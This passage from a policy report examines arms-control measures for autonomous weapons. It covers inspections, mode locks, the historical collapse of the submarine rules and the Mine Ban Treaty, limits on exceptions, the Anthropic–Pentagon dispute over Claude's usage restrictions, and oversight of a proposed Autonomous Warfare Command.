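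Inspectors could also open records at random without waiting for an accusation. If a machine had improperly selected the target in 20 of 1,000 recorded engagements, opening about 140 records would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

### Inspections, reports and locks

Other measures check the weapon itself, or rely on its owner to report mistakes.

| Measure | What it proves | What an enemy could learn | How a state could defeat it |
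|---|---|---|---|
| Software inspection | Which program was on the weapon that day | Weaknesses in how it recognises targets | Installing another program later |
| Limits on visible hardware | That range, size or payload is within the limit | Little that photographs would not show | Adding autonomy to permitted hardware |
| Incident reports | That the owner admits a mistake | Conditions in which the weapon fails | Leaving incidents out, or blaming the crew |
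| Mode locks | That someone with the code turned on the autonomous mode | When a force expects an attack, if the enemy intercepts the codes | Replacing the locked computer |

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) calls inspections a weak solution because a state can update its software after the inspectors leave, much faster than it could build new missiles. Continuous monitoring would detect the update, but on the eve of a conflict, a rival could mistake a harmless improvement for a breach. Engineers could also put the approved program on a chip that nobody can rewrite, but the army would then have to replace the chip to fix a fault or respond to a new decoy.

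Limits on hardware are easier to check than limits on software. CNAS gives the example of prohibiting all armed small drones, whatever their software, as Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. But this would also prohibit the remotely piloted drones that Ukraine depends on. A narrower option is to regulate behaviour that rivals can see, such as how closely an uncrewed warship may approach other ships.

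States have an incentive to underreport incidents, because the state that reports most honestly appears to have the worst weapons. Private monitoring can help, as it has with landmines, where researchers can count victims and identify the mines. Monitoring autonomous weapons is harder, because the wreckage of a truck rarely shows whether a person or a drone chose it as a target.

A mode lock keeps the autonomous mode off until an authorised officer enters a code, and can turn it off again after a set time. American nuclear weapons have had code locks since the 1960s. Mode locks protect against careless or disobedient crews but not against a dishonest government, which controls the codes. They could still prevent accidents. A timed lock might have returned the Patriot batteries to semi-automatic mode before they shot down the F/A-18 in 2003.

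### How the submarine rules collapsed

States may stop following a rule in wartime even if inspectors can check compliance. In the 1936 London Protocol, which Germany joined within weeks, the main naval powers agreed that submarines must follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. Before sinking a merchant ship, a submarine had to put the passengers and crew in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was suitable and land or another vessel was near. The exception was for ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

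Obeying the rule was dangerous because a submarine had to surface, where even a merchant ship's gun could cripple it. It also had no room for survivors. On the day Britain entered the war in September 1939, a German submarine sank the liner Athenia without warning, against its orders, and killed more than 100 people. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. Germany treated first the radio calls and then the guns as grounds for attack, and in October it allowed its submarines to sink enemy merchant ships without warning.

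The Allies also abandoned the rule. In May 1940, Britain ordered its submarines to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, although German submarine attacks had helped bring the country into the First World War. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because of the British order and the American campaign.

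CNAS concludes from this and similar cases that complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, which counts against a default with exceptions. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because navies needed submarines much more than they needed blinding lasers, and CNAS gives most weight to a weapon's military value. It also notes that complicated limits worked between the United States and the Soviet Union, though these covered peacetime production and deployment.

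The 1936 rule also required crews to risk their lives each time they obeyed it. A restrictive default with an exception for close defence puts crews at less risk, because a ship can still defend itself when a person would be too slow. The greater danger is that governments will stretch the exception, as Germany did when it treated a radio call as resistance. A navy could decide that a drone reporting a ship's position to an enemy missile battery is already attacking. An exception that covers only objects on course to hit the ship is harder to stretch in this way.

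### Why states left the Mine Ban Treaty

States can also abandon complete bans, as the landmine ban shows. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. In March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more flexibility and freedom of choice. Finland cited the long-term threat from Russia, with which it shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine.

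The governments promised to keep following humanitarian law, and Estonia's defence minister said the country had no plans at the time to make, stockpile or use the mines. Estonia was therefore leaving to keep that option open. A state might abandon a restrictive default for the same reason, even if its armed forces had not yet asked for a particular autonomous weapon.

The treaty requires six months' notice to withdraw, and a state that is at war when the six months end cannot leave until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not leave during the war, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that Russia gained an unfair advantage by using mines. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and some other parties objected.

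The wartime restriction may also have encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave while they were still at peace, because they might not have been able to leave once at war. Drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same dilemma. If states can leave during a war, the rule may fail when people most need it, but if they can't, the states that most fear an attack may leave early or never join.

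A temporary exception for marked and fenced minefields might have kept some of these governments in the treaty. It might also have led to more mines, since parties that stayed could have asked for the same exception. An exception is a useful alternative to withdrawal only if it is hard to get and extend.

### Safeguards and their costs

If an exception has an expiry date, the government must justify it again to keep it, but renewal can become a habit. The United States declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 40 years later. If officials approve 95% of renewals, a one-year exception lasts 20 years on average. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help. An exception might also expire during a war, so the rule could allow a short extension for a weapon that is defending people against an ongoing attack.

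Caps can limit how many weapons an exception covers, or how many targets those weapons may attack. They suit offensive weapons best. If an army may launch only ten radar-hunting drones in an operation, an error in their software can cause at most ten wrongful strikes. A cap on defensive shots would be dangerous. If an enemy knew that a ship could fire automatically only 20 times, it might send 20 decoys before the real missiles.

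Published counts show whether exceptions are spreading if they measure the right things. Suppose a government grants ten exceptions covering a total of 40 weapons one year, and two covering a total of 5,000 the next. The number of exceptions has fallen by 80%, but the number of weapons covered has risen 125-fold. The most useful counts would include weapons covered, hours in autonomous mode, engagements and known errors. An enemy could also learn from these figures, so a government might publish them a year late and combine those from different regions.

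An automatic return to the default stops crews from leaving a weapon in autonomous mode out of habit, but only if the timer is short enough. In the Houthi attack of December 2023, a drone or missile arrived about every 35 minutes on average. If the mode had ended an hour after the latest threat, evenly spaced arrivals would have kept it on throughout the attack, although crews would have had plenty of time between them. A ten-minute timer would have turned it off between threats, but a crew would have had to turn it back on if several missiles suddenly appeared together. A warning before the mode ends, with a simple way to extend it, would reduce that risk but also make it easier to extend the mode without thinking.

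The last safeguard is to suspend a weapon's exception after a wrongful engagement until investigators find the cause. The restrictions that followed the F/A-18 shootdown show how much harm a broad suspension can do, and an enemy could stage an incident to cause one. A suspension should therefore cover only the mode and conditions involved, and leave crews free to fire with human approval. Even a narrow suspension leaves a base less protected when missiles arrive too quickly for approval, so a commander may need the power to restore the mode during an attack, and would be held accountable for that decision afterwards.

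### When a supplier refuses

A company that makes military software can set its own limits on how the military uses it. Anthropic, an American AI company, did this with Claude, a language model that US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon could use Claude for tasks such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans.

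In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its term, which was stricter than the government's own policy because the US directive does not ban autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepted that fully autonomous weapons might become critical for national defence, but argued that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to control them and that proper safeguards do not exist. He also wrote that the company had offered to help improve the reliability of these systems and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

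The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in lawful military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's safeguards and an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about a military operation. The Pentagon said these questions made it doubt whether the software would keep working. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supported the Pentagon, arguing that a company may decline the government's business but should not get its product embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

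In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court set one aside, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract term, not for its opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

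The second designation stands for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed similar pro-executive rulings.

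Anthropic's limit existed only in the contract, which made it a poor way to catch a breach. The company could not enforce the limit technically, see the Pentagon's prompts, or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it. But Anthropic trains each new version, and the appeals judges reasoned that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models forever. A supplier in this position therefore still has a good deal of control over the weapon's replacement.

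The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company sought control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is right, the arrangement would have been useless in an emergency that leaves 12 seconds to decide. A supplier, like a government, would have to agree to such an exception in advance. Ships' guns already have their own firing software, though, so Anthropic's limit would have had little effect on close missile defence.

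Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, which limits what any one company's refusal can achieve. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. In a dissent from the September ruling, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Even if every supplier refused, the result would depend on executives whom voters cannot remove. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that some lawmakers want Congress to set the rules instead.

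Suppliers could be more useful as a source of evidence. Officials who grant exceptions could require suppliers to disclose a weapon's known weaknesses, and the officials could then explain in writing why it is safe enough anyway. This would leave the decision with the government. Most suppliers would be tempted to understate their products' faults, so officials would still need their own tests.

### Can the Autonomous Warfare Command police itself?

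In September 2026, Hegseth announced a US Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the armed forces' use of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the Pentagon memorandum, dated 30 November, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not pass. Each armed service will also set up its own component, Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

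The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than what they destroy. The mission as Vincent quotes it doesn't mention limits on autonomy, but this doesn't show that the command will ignore them, since the Pentagon's other rules would still apply. Unmanned systems also need not be autonomous. The command could buy 100,000 remotely piloted drones without needing an exception to a semi-autonomous default.

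The command would have some advantages as an enforcer. It could require every service to use the same engagement records and mode locks, and it would probably be the first to know if one software fault affected several kinds of drone. Congress would also have one commander to question.

But that commander will be under pressure to deliver drones quickly, and refusing or suspending an exception slows delivery. The US Atomic Energy Commission combined similar roles, both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. In 1974, after years of complaints that promotion had weakened regulation, Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

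A similar split would let the command keep the records and switch off a faulty weapon, while officials outside it grant exceptions and audit their use. The 2023 directive already assigns senior review to officials who would be outside the command. But the Pentagon is revising the directive, and most of these officials answer to the secretary who proposed the command. An auditor that reports to Congress would be more independent.

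The auditor would also need enough staff. If checking one engagement record takes ten hours, a random sample of 140 would take one analyst about 35 weeks. The Pentagon's operational test office has the relevant expertise and could help if Congress rejects the proposed cut to its funding.
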